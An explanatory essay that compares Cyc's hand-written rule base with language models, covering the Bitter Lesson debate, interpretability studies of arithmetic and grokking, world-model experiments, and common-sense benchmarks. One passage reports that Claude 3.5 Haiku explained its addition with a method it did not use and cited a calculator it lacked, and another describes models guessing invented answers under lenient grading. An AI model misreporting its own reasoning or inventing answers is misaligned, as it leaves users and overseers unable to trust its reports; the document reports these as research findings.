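The standard reason for calling Cyc and language models opposites comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that computation keeps getting cheaper, but most researchers work as if they will always have the same amount of it. In that case, one of the few ways to improve a program is to build in what they know about the problem. He says this is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off, partly because the additions make the program too complicated to benefit from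 faster computers. The breakthrough eventually comes from people who use a general method that does benefit from them.

Sutton's examples include chess, where the massive search that beat the world champion in 1997 outperformed programs based on human understanding of the game. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical methods beat entries that built in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. He identifies search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving with more computation.

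The essay doesn't mention Cyc, but Sutton said in a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that the essay owed a lot to his experience of living through symbolic AI. Cyc fits his account well. Faster computers sped up its inference engines but did little to help people write rules. Developers of language models can buy more computation and use it directly for training.

Lenat tried something like Sutton's remedy before he turned to encoding knowledge by hand. His earlier programs, AM and EURISKO, were search programs. But by his estimate EURISKO ran for only about 1,300 hours, on an early 1980s computer, and it searched with rules of thumb that he had largely written himself. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about what search and learning can do with a billion times more computation.

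### Whose knowledge

Many people cited Sutton's essay in support of building larger language models. Sutton is less sure that it supports them. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he agreed that the models use massive computation but also called them "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the approach that loses. In the 2026 interview he called them both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They made it possible to use far more computation, but they depend on a finite supply of text.

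The linguist and computer scientist Anna Rogers develops this objection in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026). Sutton warned researchers against building their own understanding of a problem into a program. Rogers thinks this leaves a loophole for the knowledge of everyone who wrote the training text. In chess or Go, a program can generate as many games as it needs and choose which positions to learn from, but people have to write text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. In her view, scaling has made AI more dependent on handmade knowledge and given researchers less control over that knowledge.

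Rogers also finds manual work inside the laboratories. Developers test different mixtures of training text and keep the one that scores best on chosen benchmarks. She likens this to old rule-based AI, except that researchers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern instead of writing hundreds of patterns by hand. Any sample covers the common patterns, but nobody knows which rare ones are missing, so developers keep fixing individual failures as they turn up.

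The comparison is apt in that, in both cases, people look at what the system gets wrong, decide which failures matter and add something to correct them. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with junk text also shows how much the choice of text can matter. But when they put a special marker in front of every useful passage, the loss fell from twentyfold to twofold. The marker could be the website's name, and the network learned on its own which sources were useful. One human decision of this kind can affect billions of tokens, while 80 minutes of a Cycorp employee's work added one rule. A network trained on examples may also find a pattern that covers cases nobody selected.

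Rogers's other evidence is weaker. She points out that OpenAI had exclusive access to data for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, when it reported its results, and takes this as a sign that even a leading company found task-specific human knowledge the best strategy. She adds that Google's Gemini 3 reportedly did better without such access, though she is wary of any score from a closed system. Her claim that the long tail will remain "forever out of our reach" is too strong, at least for facts, because Li's larger models did reach further into it, though each step took many times more parameters.

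Sutton's essay is broader than Rogers allows. Sutton ends by asking for agents that can discover as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered." He thus advises against building in the contents of human knowledge as well as researchers' ideas about how to think. Cyc goes against both parts of this advice, because its staff supplied the contents and programmed many of the methods for using them. Developers of language models follow the advice about methods much more closely, since the models learn most of their methods in training, but they get nearly all the contents from people.

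### Human text as a starting point

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) accepts that language models depend on human knowledge but doesn't think this matters much. Like Rogers, he uses "human knowledge" to mean the content of text that people wrote, and he asks what it makes possible next. He borrows a comparison between training text and fossil fuels from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. Coal and oil will run out, but nobody could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. In the same way, a model could learn from human text first and then from the results of its own actions.

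Reinforcement learning depends on its starting point, because a program that learns from reward has to succeed occasionally to learn anything. Suppose the only right answer is a particular sequence of ten tokens, and the program picks each one at random from 50,000. It will succeed about once in 10^47 attempts. If pretraining has raised its chance of getting each token right to one half, it will succeed about once in a thousand. Patel points out that developers used reinforcement learning on pretrained models to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that nobody knew how to do it without pretraining.

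The plan resembles Lenat's knowledge pump, though Cyc never got past the stage in which people supply the knowledge. The Olympiad result came from the next stage, but mathematics is a favourable case because a program can often check the answer. Sutton told Patel that finding a proof is quite different from learning how the physical world behaves.

Sutton also objected to calling human text a starting point. He argued that prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, and that a system that only imitates people has no goal and so no way to find out whether a guess was right. This is a fair description of pretraining, but less so of a model that then gets a reward for correct proofs. He also objected that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and then moved to methods that scale, but in practice they became attached to the knowledge. In 2026 he repeated that using human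 knowledge and using methods that scale need not conflict in principle.

Go programs provide evidence for both Sutton and Patel. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from human games, and its successor, AlphaZero, learned only by playing against itself. AlphaZero was better, as Sutton would predict, but Patel notes that AlphaGo was already superhuman and that AlphaZero used much more computation. He expects the first generally intelligent systems to come from language models, and their successors to learn in a way closer to what Sutton wants.

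OpenMined's *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* makes a general argument from that saving in computation. It defines human knowledge as everything we inherit, from the design of the brain to the contents of libraries. A program that learned all this from nothing might have to repeat evolution, which the essay estimates at more than 10^50 operations, counting the nervous activity of every animal involved. Training a current model takes around 10^26, so on these figures inheriting the results reduces the computation by a factor of at least 10^24.

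The figure for evolution is extremely rough, and nobody proposes to repeat evolution animal by animal. AlphaZero didn't need to evolve a brain before it could learn Go. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi reports Patel's objection that we inherit from evolution a way of finding knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, replied that developers are not trying to build animals. Willison quotes him as saying that they are building "ghosts or spirits" that imitate what people have put on the internet.

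Developers can also use models to write more training text, but that may not reduce the dependence on people. Rogers argues that generated text can teach a model the form of a summary or a quiz, but can't supply new facts to put in it. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder of Oak Lab, said that someone has to decide which generated text is worth learning from, and asked who would produce it if all the engineers went on holiday. The interviewer suggested that the loss would show which text was useful. A reader's comment on Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* raises the possibility that leading companies will automate much of this research. AI systems could then make many of the choices that Rogers compares to writing rules, but they would still need a source of facts that nobody has written down.

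## How stored knowledge is applied to new cases

A language model can hold far more facts than Cyc, but stored facts are useful only if the system can find the right ones and apply them to cases nobody prepared it for. Cyc did this by chaining rules together. If a language model also chains rules, but learned them from text, any difficulty that comes from relying on rules should affect both. If training produces something else, we may learn little about language models from Cyc's difficulties with reasoning.

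### Dreyfus on relevance and skill

From the 1960s onwards, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that programs could not become intelligent by following stored rules. He criticised Cyc in the new introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), the last edition of his best-known book.

One of his examples is betting on horses. People usually consider things like a horse's age, past races and jockey. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner, and either could decide the race. Someone who hears about the fight sees immediately that it matters. For a program to do the same, its builders would have to enter facts about allergies and about how people treat employers they are angry with. The program would then have to sort through these facts before every bet, although almost none would apply. The builders could add rules about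 which facts to consider in which situations, but those rules have exceptions, so the program would need more rules for applying them, and so on without end.

Dreyfus also objected that skill is not a list of statements. A learner driver may follow a rule to change gear at a certain speed. An experienced driver takes account of the hill, the load and the sound of the engine without consulting a rule, and usually couldn't state one. Dreyfus thought that experts stop using rules altogether, rather than continuing to follow them unconsciously.

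To avoid an endless series of rules, a system must at some point select a rule without consulting another, but every computer program does that. Mycin, for example, tried every rule that could bear on its current question. The practical difficulty is selecting well among millions of rules. The objection about skill is harder for Cyc's builders to answer, because they could enter only what someone was able to state.

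### Written and learned defaults

Lenat used contexts to handle relevance and default rules to handle exceptions. When Cyc has to predict the result of a horse race, for example, its engines can ignore any context unrelated to horses or sport. One default rule is that a horse will run about as well as it did in its recent races, but a rule about sick animals can provide an argument against that prediction. Cyc collects and weighs the arguments on both sides, so the original rule doesn't have to list every exception.

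This handles exceptions well, but someone still has to choose the contexts, and Cyc has to find the rule about sick animals. In practice, its programmers did much of the selection in advance by writing specialised engines.

A language model selects relevant knowledge and applies it in the same calculation, using parameters set during training. Its components respond to the prompt with different strengths, and many contribute almost nothing to a given answer. Because the model has no separate step for selecting rules, it avoids Dreyfus's regress, in which each rule needs another rule to determine when it applies. The calculation can still give too much weight to irrelevant information.

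In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic describe something like a default rule inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They identified features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to something recognisable, and traced how these strengthen or weaken one another. When a user asks a question, "can't answer" features are active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features that suppress them, and the model answers that he plays basketball. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't, so the model declines to name a sport. When the researchers artificially strengthened the "known answer" features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

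The learned exception is cruder than one a person would write. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The researchers suspect that his name was familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, even though the model didn't have the answer. Anyone writing the rule for Cyc would have known that having heard of a researcher is different from knowing their papers. The researchers warn that they had to make large changes to the features to get these effects, so they have probably found only part of the mechanism.

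Dreyfus was more hopeful about neural networks than about rule bases because a network can learn from examples that nobody has put into words. But he doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared much of our bodies and needs. A reader commenting on the newsletter Understanding AI applies Dreyfus's point about skill to language models, and thinks they improve on expert systems because training gives them a kind of practice. On a user's own task, though, the reader thinks they can do no better than the instructions the user can write down, unless developers add the task to later training.

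### Half a million sums

Addition is a good place to look for rules inside a network because its general method is well known. In his 2007 parable "Artificial Addition", Yudkowsky imagined a world in which people can add but don't know how they do it, and researchers try to build a machine that can add too. Some enter facts one at a time, such as "seven plus six is thirteen". Others want the machine to learn sums by reading the web. None of them knows the short procedure that works for any two numbers. Yudkowsky was mocking projects like Cyc, but learning from the web is also roughly the approach that language model developers later took.

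Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined what such reading produces. They gave short problems such as "226 − 68 =" to four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, focusing on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Each answer was a number up to 1,000, which Llama 3 writes as a single token, so the model could not generate it digit by digit.

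To find the parts responsible, they replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. The components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. Within the later layers, only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were needed for each operation. (A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer calculates along the way.)

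Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active in subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it makes all the answers in that range more probable. Others respond to even numbers or to particular remainders. It takes several such patterns together to identify the answer. Suppose some neurons make answers ending in 8 more probable, and others do the same for answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Between 150 and 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of these only 158 leaves a remainder of 2.

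An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to patterns of this kind. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy didn't fall to zero because other patterns still supported the right answer. These patterns built up gradually during training. In the model whose earlier versions were available, the researchers found no sign of a different method before this one.

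Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Unlike each sum listed in Yudkowsky's parable, a neuron that responds to a range or a remainder applies to thousands of the roughly half a million ways to add two whole numbers without exceeding 1,000. But the method isn't reliable. The problems the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average than those it got right, although the researchers had expected them to have too few. The model went wrong because these neurons, which correspond to relevant rules in Cyc, gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

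They concluded that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training or network design. That goes further than their evidence, because they deliberately chose problems that left no room for a model to write out its working. A model that does so can use the school method, one digit at a time. They also note that models which split numbers into single digits might work differently.

Anthropic's researchers found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, some features estimate the sum while others find its last digit. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. This is a small lookup table, because a hundred pairs of final digits cover all whole numbers. When the model was asked how it had added the numbers, its explanation described the school method of carrying the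 one. In another test, its explanation of how it found a cosine cited a calculator, which it didn't have. Cyc's engines could show the steps they had taken, whereas a language model's explanation is more generated text and may not match the calculation.

### A network that learned a general method

Training can also produce a complete method. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied small networks trained only on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock because the count starts again after 12.

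The networks first memorised the sums in their training data and did badly on others. Much later in training, they began to get the others right, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues worked out the calculation inside the networks and found that they had converted addition into rotation. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps. The network turns each number into an angle, represented by its sine and cosine. It then combines the angles with formulas from school trigonometry, such as this one, in which w is the angle for one hour:

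```
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)
```

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. On a 12-hour clock, 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, which is 2 o'clock. The score for 2 is 1, and the score for 3 is 0.87.

On a clock with 100 hours, neighbouring answers would be 3.6 degrees apart, and an answer one hour off would score 0.998. The networks therefore use several angles, like clock hands that turn at different speeds. A hand that turns 37 times as fast puts the same neighbours 133 degrees apart. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda's team found between three and eight speeds in each network.

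Nanda's team tracked this calculation during training and saw the general method develop gradually before the sudden improvement in test results, while the networks still relied on memorised sums. The networks removed those sums only after the method had developed. This supports Branwen's argument that a general method can replace memorised sums. It also shows that Yudkowsky's researchers could have obtained a method without understanding addition, if their training procedure had found one.

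However, a network trained on a 100-hour clock can apply the method only to that clock, not to one with 101 hours or to ordinary sums. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* also summarises earlier work in which different training settings produced different calculations for the same task. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the rotation method in another kind of network, one that generates images of numbers.

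Training data probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Nanda's networks were trained only on sums and saw the same ones repeatedly. Sums are a tiny part of a language model's training text, so once the model has heuristics that usually work, a better method would lower its loss very little.

### Many skills and a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a language model is an enormous collection of separate facts, methods and other skills, and that this is why loss falls along a power law. A model either has or lacks each of these.

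Their derivation is short. Rank the skills by how often text requires them, and suppose that the skill in position k is needed for a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(1+α), where α is a positive number. Suppose also that each prediction requires one skill, and that having the skill always reduces the error by the same amount. A model then does best to learn the most common skills first. Once it has learned n of them, the loss it could still avoid comes from predictions that need the skills further down the list:

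```
avoidable loss ∝ 1/(n+1)^(1+α) + 1/(n+2)^(1+α) + ... ≈ 1/(α × n^α)
```

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model with ten times the parameters has ten times the skills, so its avoidable loss falls in proportion to 1/N^α. This has the same form as the term for model size in Hoffmann's formula, where the exponent was 0.34. With that value for α, the share of predictions that still need a missing skill would be:

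| Skills learned | Predictions that need a missing skill |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9% |
| 10,000 | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8% |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 skills adds 90,000 of them, and together they help with only about 2% of predictions.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to show that the mechanism works. It had 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each, a network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros included an odd or even number of ones. Networks learned each subtask quite abruptly, but they learned different subtasks at different network sizes, and the average loss fell smoothly as the networks grew.

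The evidence from real language models is weaker. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted well and grouped those that seemed to depend on the same parameters. Some groups made sense as skills, such as continuing a numbered list. If the theory is right, the sizes of the groups should fall as a power law with an exponent of about 1.08. The researchers measured 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Most tokens also became easier to predict at several model sizes rather than one, so under the theory each would have to depend on several skills. The researchers admit that learning may not consist of separate steps.

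Their theory also predicts how loss depends on the amount of training text, with an exponent of α/(1+α). Hoffmann's published constants give 0.25, close to the fitted 0.28. The corrected constants give 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37, so loss falls faster with more text than the theory predicts. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory also usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training, and suggests alternative models that still divide learning into skills.

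If something like this theory is right, a language model grows rather like a rule base. Each addition is useful less often than the one before, and progress doesn't speed up at any size. Cyc would have followed a similar curve if its staff had always entered the most useful remaining rule. They had to guess which rule that was, whereas training tends to find the common skills first without anyone ranking them. A single learned skill can also be a method, like Nanda's rotations, that replaces thousands of separate facts.

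But the theory can't be used as evidence against a threshold, because it assumes there isn't one. It treats skills as independent, whereas Lenat's whole case for a threshold was that knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire. Michaud and colleagues themselves say it might be better to treat skills as interdependent. The theory does suggest a limit to what adding parameters alone can achieve. As *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, training on the same text again does not add rare skills that the text never required, so a larger network also needs new text.

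### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found in the early 17th century that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits with a law of gravity, which relates force to mass and distance and also applies to tides and falling objects. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

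Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or about 20 billion tokens. It predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it, training it a little further on the new task of predicting the force on each planet. A network that already used Newton's law should need only a few examples to learn this task.

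Its answers were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for formulas to find the law the answers followed in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m)), where m is the mass of one of the two bodies, so the force did not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from the answers of a simple program that had the true positions, speeds and masses.

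Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. Their networks' moves were nearly always legal. But when the researchers fine-tuned the networks to reproduce the board, the networks often produced a wrong board on which the same moves were legal, which showed that they had learned little about the board beyond what they needed to predict the next move.

The team also ran a small test on three commercial models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model got 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to estimate the force at the rest. Most results were poor. Any of these models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so this looks like a failure to see that a known rule applies, which is Dreyfus's problem of relevance. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, and much stronger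 models have since replaced all three.

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge that Vafa's team was looking for. The researchers repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and estimated the force as a weighted sum of the numbers inside it. On unfamiliar solar systems, the estimate had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples all had a star of the same mass, and the network apparently lost information about speed and distance while adapting to them.

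This is a good reason to distrust the five strange formulas. But it doesn't show that the network used the force to predict orbits, because information can be present in a network without affecting its predictions. Vafa's team had already raised this objection to reading quantities out of networks.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the form of the data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so the network had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring positions. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not calculate gravity. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

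What these networks learned depended on how much of the orbit they were given. With the last 100 positions, they learned something like Kepler's account, representing the shape of the ellipse almost exactly and the force less precisely. Networks given only the last two positions represented the force almost exactly and the ellipse less precisely, which is something like Newton's account.

The networks with the long view also predicted orbits more accurately. This counts against the argument that better prediction requires deeper understanding, because the more accurate networks had learned the shallower theory. But every orbit in the data was an ellipse, so the task required only Kepler's account. Newton's law would have been more useful if the networks had also had to predict tides and falling objects. This is a reason to use broad training data, though none of these orbit experiments tested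 the idea.

Systems that act can also succeed without an accurate model of their surroundings. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) examined programs that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a pole balanced on a cart, partly by predicting the effects of their actions. Some programs performed well even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. When the researchers removed one program's other learned parts and made it plan from its predictions alone, it did much worse on the tasks where those predictions were poor. Across 30 tasks, another version's performance had no clear relation to the accuracy of its predictions.

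The results for video models are more favourable. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tested six models that had learned to predict video without physics-specific training. Given two seconds of initial motion, five of them reproduced every group of physical laws tested, including an effect that had barely appeared in their training data. Two models trained from scratch matched the test data more closely but failed on unfamiliar scenes that the broadly trained models could handle. Lenat had expected breadth to bring this kind of advantage.

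## How each approach has done on tests of common sense and on rare cases

One way to compare language models with rule bases is to give both the same everyday questions and count the right answers. For most of the 2010s, the best-known questions of this kind involved working out what an ambiguous pronoun in a sentence referred to.

### The councilmen and the demonstrators

The computer scientist Terry Winograd gave an example in his 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Readers make the switch without noticing. They seem to rely on knowing that a council has reason to refuse a group a permit if it fears the group will be violent, but rarely if the group itself fears violence.

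Lenat's pair about the police and the protestors works the same way. He wrote in 1995 that "statistics, colocation, and frequency do not resolve such questions", but that they become trivial for a program given a few facts about police and demonstrators. He also gave the example of a typing error in which Huck rests his bare toes on a "warm rough wooden sock". A program that only counts which words occur together would not flag "sock" near "toes", but anyone who knows what socks are made of can guess that the writer meant "dock".

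In 2011, the AI researcher Hector Levesque published a test made of such sentences, the Winograd Schema Challenge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) sets out its rules. Each problem is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two and have different answers. Levesque excluded pairs that a program could solve just by knowing what kind of thing each noun is. For example, if some women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant, "they" can't be the pills. He also excluded pairs that a program could solve by simple word associations, such as one in which a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast.

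The test used one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a trick that ignored the changed word, such as always choosing the nearer noun, would be right half the time, no better than guessing. Good pairs were hard to write. Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the standard set has only 273 sentences.

### From guessing to 90%

The challenge ran only once as a competition, in 2016, with 60 pronoun problems taken mostly from existing texts. The best of the six programs scored 58%. Most of the others relied on stored knowledge, but their builders had included only what the published examples required, and these programs did no better than chance on new examples.

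Language models then improved rapidly. To test one, a researcher can replace "they" with each candidate and compare the probabilities the model gives the two resulting sentences. The table includes results for WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems that other researchers paid online workers to write. BERT, RoBERTa and T5 are early language models. Extra training here means training on pronoun problems or similar questions.

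| System | Extra training | Original 273 sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program, 2018 | None | 57.1% | – |
| Small language model, 2018 | None | 63.7% | – |
| GPT-2, 2019 | None | 70.7% | – |
| BERT, 2019 | Yes | 72.5% | – |
| RoBERTa, 2019 | Yes | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3, 2020 | None | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| T5, 2021 | Yes | – | 91.3% |
| People | None | 92.1% (on 143 pairs) | 94% |

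The rows for GPT-2 and GPT-3 are the most relevant to the effect of scale alone. The two models have much the same design, but GPT-3 has over 100 times as many parameters and was trained on far more text. Its error rate was 11.7%, compared with 29.3% for GPT-2.

Cycorp published no score for Cyc on either set, so the nearest evidence comes from other programs that reasoned from explicit knowledge. The program in the table was the first of these to beat chance on the whole set. In 2019, Sharma's reasoning program solved 84.2% of a slightly larger set when people had translated the sentences and supplied the background knowledge. It solved fewer than 50% when another program did the translating.

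Sharma's result fits Cyc's trouble with English. Explicit knowledge and logic could handle most of the sentences, as Lenat had thought, but only after a person had put everything into the right form. He was wrong to think that statistics could not handle them, though he may have been right about the statistics of his day, which mostly counted words that occurred near one another. A large network can use the whole sentence and patterns across billions of others.

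### Leaked sentences and surface cues

Davis and Marcus, who worked on the 2022 retrospective, don't think the models' success proved they had common sense. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would lead to clever tricks for one narrow task. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said a smart graduate student could probably solve it. Kocijan was a graduate student when he built what the retrospective calls the first system to do much better than chance.

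Some of the sentences contained cues that Levesque meant to exclude. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and hardly ever about repairing trees. A 2018 study found 37 such sentences among the 273. But a program that solved all 37 and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so these cues can't explain a score of 90%.

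Leaks are a more serious worry, because the sentences had been on the web for years and may have been in the text used to train the models. The best control is a test of about 145 unpublished sentences. RoBERTa scored 85.6% on these, compared with 90.1% on the published set. Another system scored higher on the unpublished sentences (89%) than on the published ones (75.1%). Memorised answers therefore can't account for most of the success of these two models. Kocijan and colleagues list no result on the unpublished sentences for GPT-3, which was trained on much more web text.

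Stricter tests lowered the scores. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues changed the form of the task, the training and the marking, and the models did significantly worse. Marking affects the score because a model that gets 90% of single sentences right may get both sentences right in only 80% of pairs. However, the study covered only models with extra training on such problems, not models like GPT-3. Swapping the two candidates in a sentence also lowered neural networks' scores but made no difference to the rule-based program in the table. As of 2022, models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the correct explanation for the choice.

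WinoGrande's creators tried to remove surface cues automatically. They trained many simple classifiers on numbers that RoBERTa produced for each sentence, and discarded sentences that more than 75% of the classifiers got right, because those sentences probably contained a giveaway. About 12,000 sentences remained. But the filter often removed only one sentence of a pair, although pairing had been Levesque's main protection against tricks. By Kocijan and colleagues' count, 56% of the remaining sentences had no partner. Some bad sentences also remained, including one about a waiter who couldn't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the tables, or the tablecloths, "were square".

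Kocijan and colleagues conclude that they were wrong to assume that a program needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. A believer in scaling would say that the models had learned the common sense from text. In either case, Lenat's argument for first entering knowledge by hand fails, because these programs made a great deal of progress in reading without hand-entered knowledge.

The dispute matters more for judging how far language models have come. By 2022 Davis had a list of 157 tests of common sense, almost none of which let a model answer in its own words. In a survey published the following year, he concluded that many such tests were flawed and that large parts of common sense remained untested. The Winograd sentences barely cover what people know about other people's beliefs, or about how cloth and other flexible things behave.

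### Trick questions and unfamiliar games

Newer tests are designed so that memorised answers don't help. SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, most of them unpublished. In one of the public questions, someone puts ice cubes in a pan while frying an egg. The question gives enough numbers for a small calculation, then asks how many whole ice cubes are left. The answer is none, because they melt. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each model answers every question five times, and each question has six options, so guessing would score about 17%.

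GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 17.8% on SimpleBench. By November 2025 the top score was 76.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Fable later scored 81.9%, and Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) gives 86.6% for Fable 5.1 in September 2026, though Tabbit could not recheck that figure against the original. The best models are now roughly level with the human baseline of 83.7%, which comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each and could easily be off by 5 points.

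In the November 2025 results, Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored 23.0%, and the later Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, scored 19.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44.9% when it answered without a long stretch of written reasoning and 46.4% with one. Neither size nor extra reasoning made much difference in these cases, although the two Llama models also differ in their training. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14 points more than its predecessor, but Google does not disclose the size of either model, so we can't say how much of the gain came from scale.

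ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system copes with situations nobody has prepared it for. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games require very basic notions but no facts about the everyday world. R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%.

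GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% on non-public games with a standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In that setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own setup, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The gain was largest at the low reasoning setting, where the score rose from 17.5% to 98.0% with the same parameters. A low score on a long task may therefore reflect how developers handle a model's memory as much as what it learned in training.

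ARC Prize's statement that people can solve all the games doesn't mean that a typical person can. In twelve of the games listed in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 68 of 151 attempts (45%) succeeded, and only 2 of 12 people solved the hardest game. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* similarly argues that the human score listed for the previous version of the test should be about 53%, not 100%.

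ARC Prize also compares how many moves people and models make. For each level, it took the median among the people who finished, so people who gave up don't lower the standard. Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer moves than models even after models could finish the games.

Astra's notes during the games look like a small rule base. It recorded where objects were and how they interacted, and planned in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Astra worked out new rules during play, whereas Cyc's engineers wrote rules in advance for situations they could foresee. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence.

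Everyday requests are often less definite. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty telling what a user wanted. This is one commentator's judgment, based partly on other users' reports. He thinks earlier models had largely overcome this problem. If he is right, newer models can lose some common sense while their scores on difficult problems rise.

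### Rare facts and guesses

Rare facts test stored knowledge more directly than trick questions do. In 2023 Kandpal and colleagues searched training text for documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The more such documents there were, the more often models answered correctly. Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy improved slowly with size.

Models have since become much larger, but in tests in 2026 Bojie Li still found that each tenfold increase in size added about the same number of obscure facts. Many products avoid part of the problem by letting a model search the web. Some models have also become much better at declining to answer instead of answering wrongly.

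The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. When it introduced the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give an invented answer than a correct one. It blamed the usual way of grading, which gives a point for a right answer and takes nothing away for a wrong one. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.1 points on average under the usual grading and declining earns none, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the same guess earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, so the model should decline.

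Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as follows:

```
rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)
```

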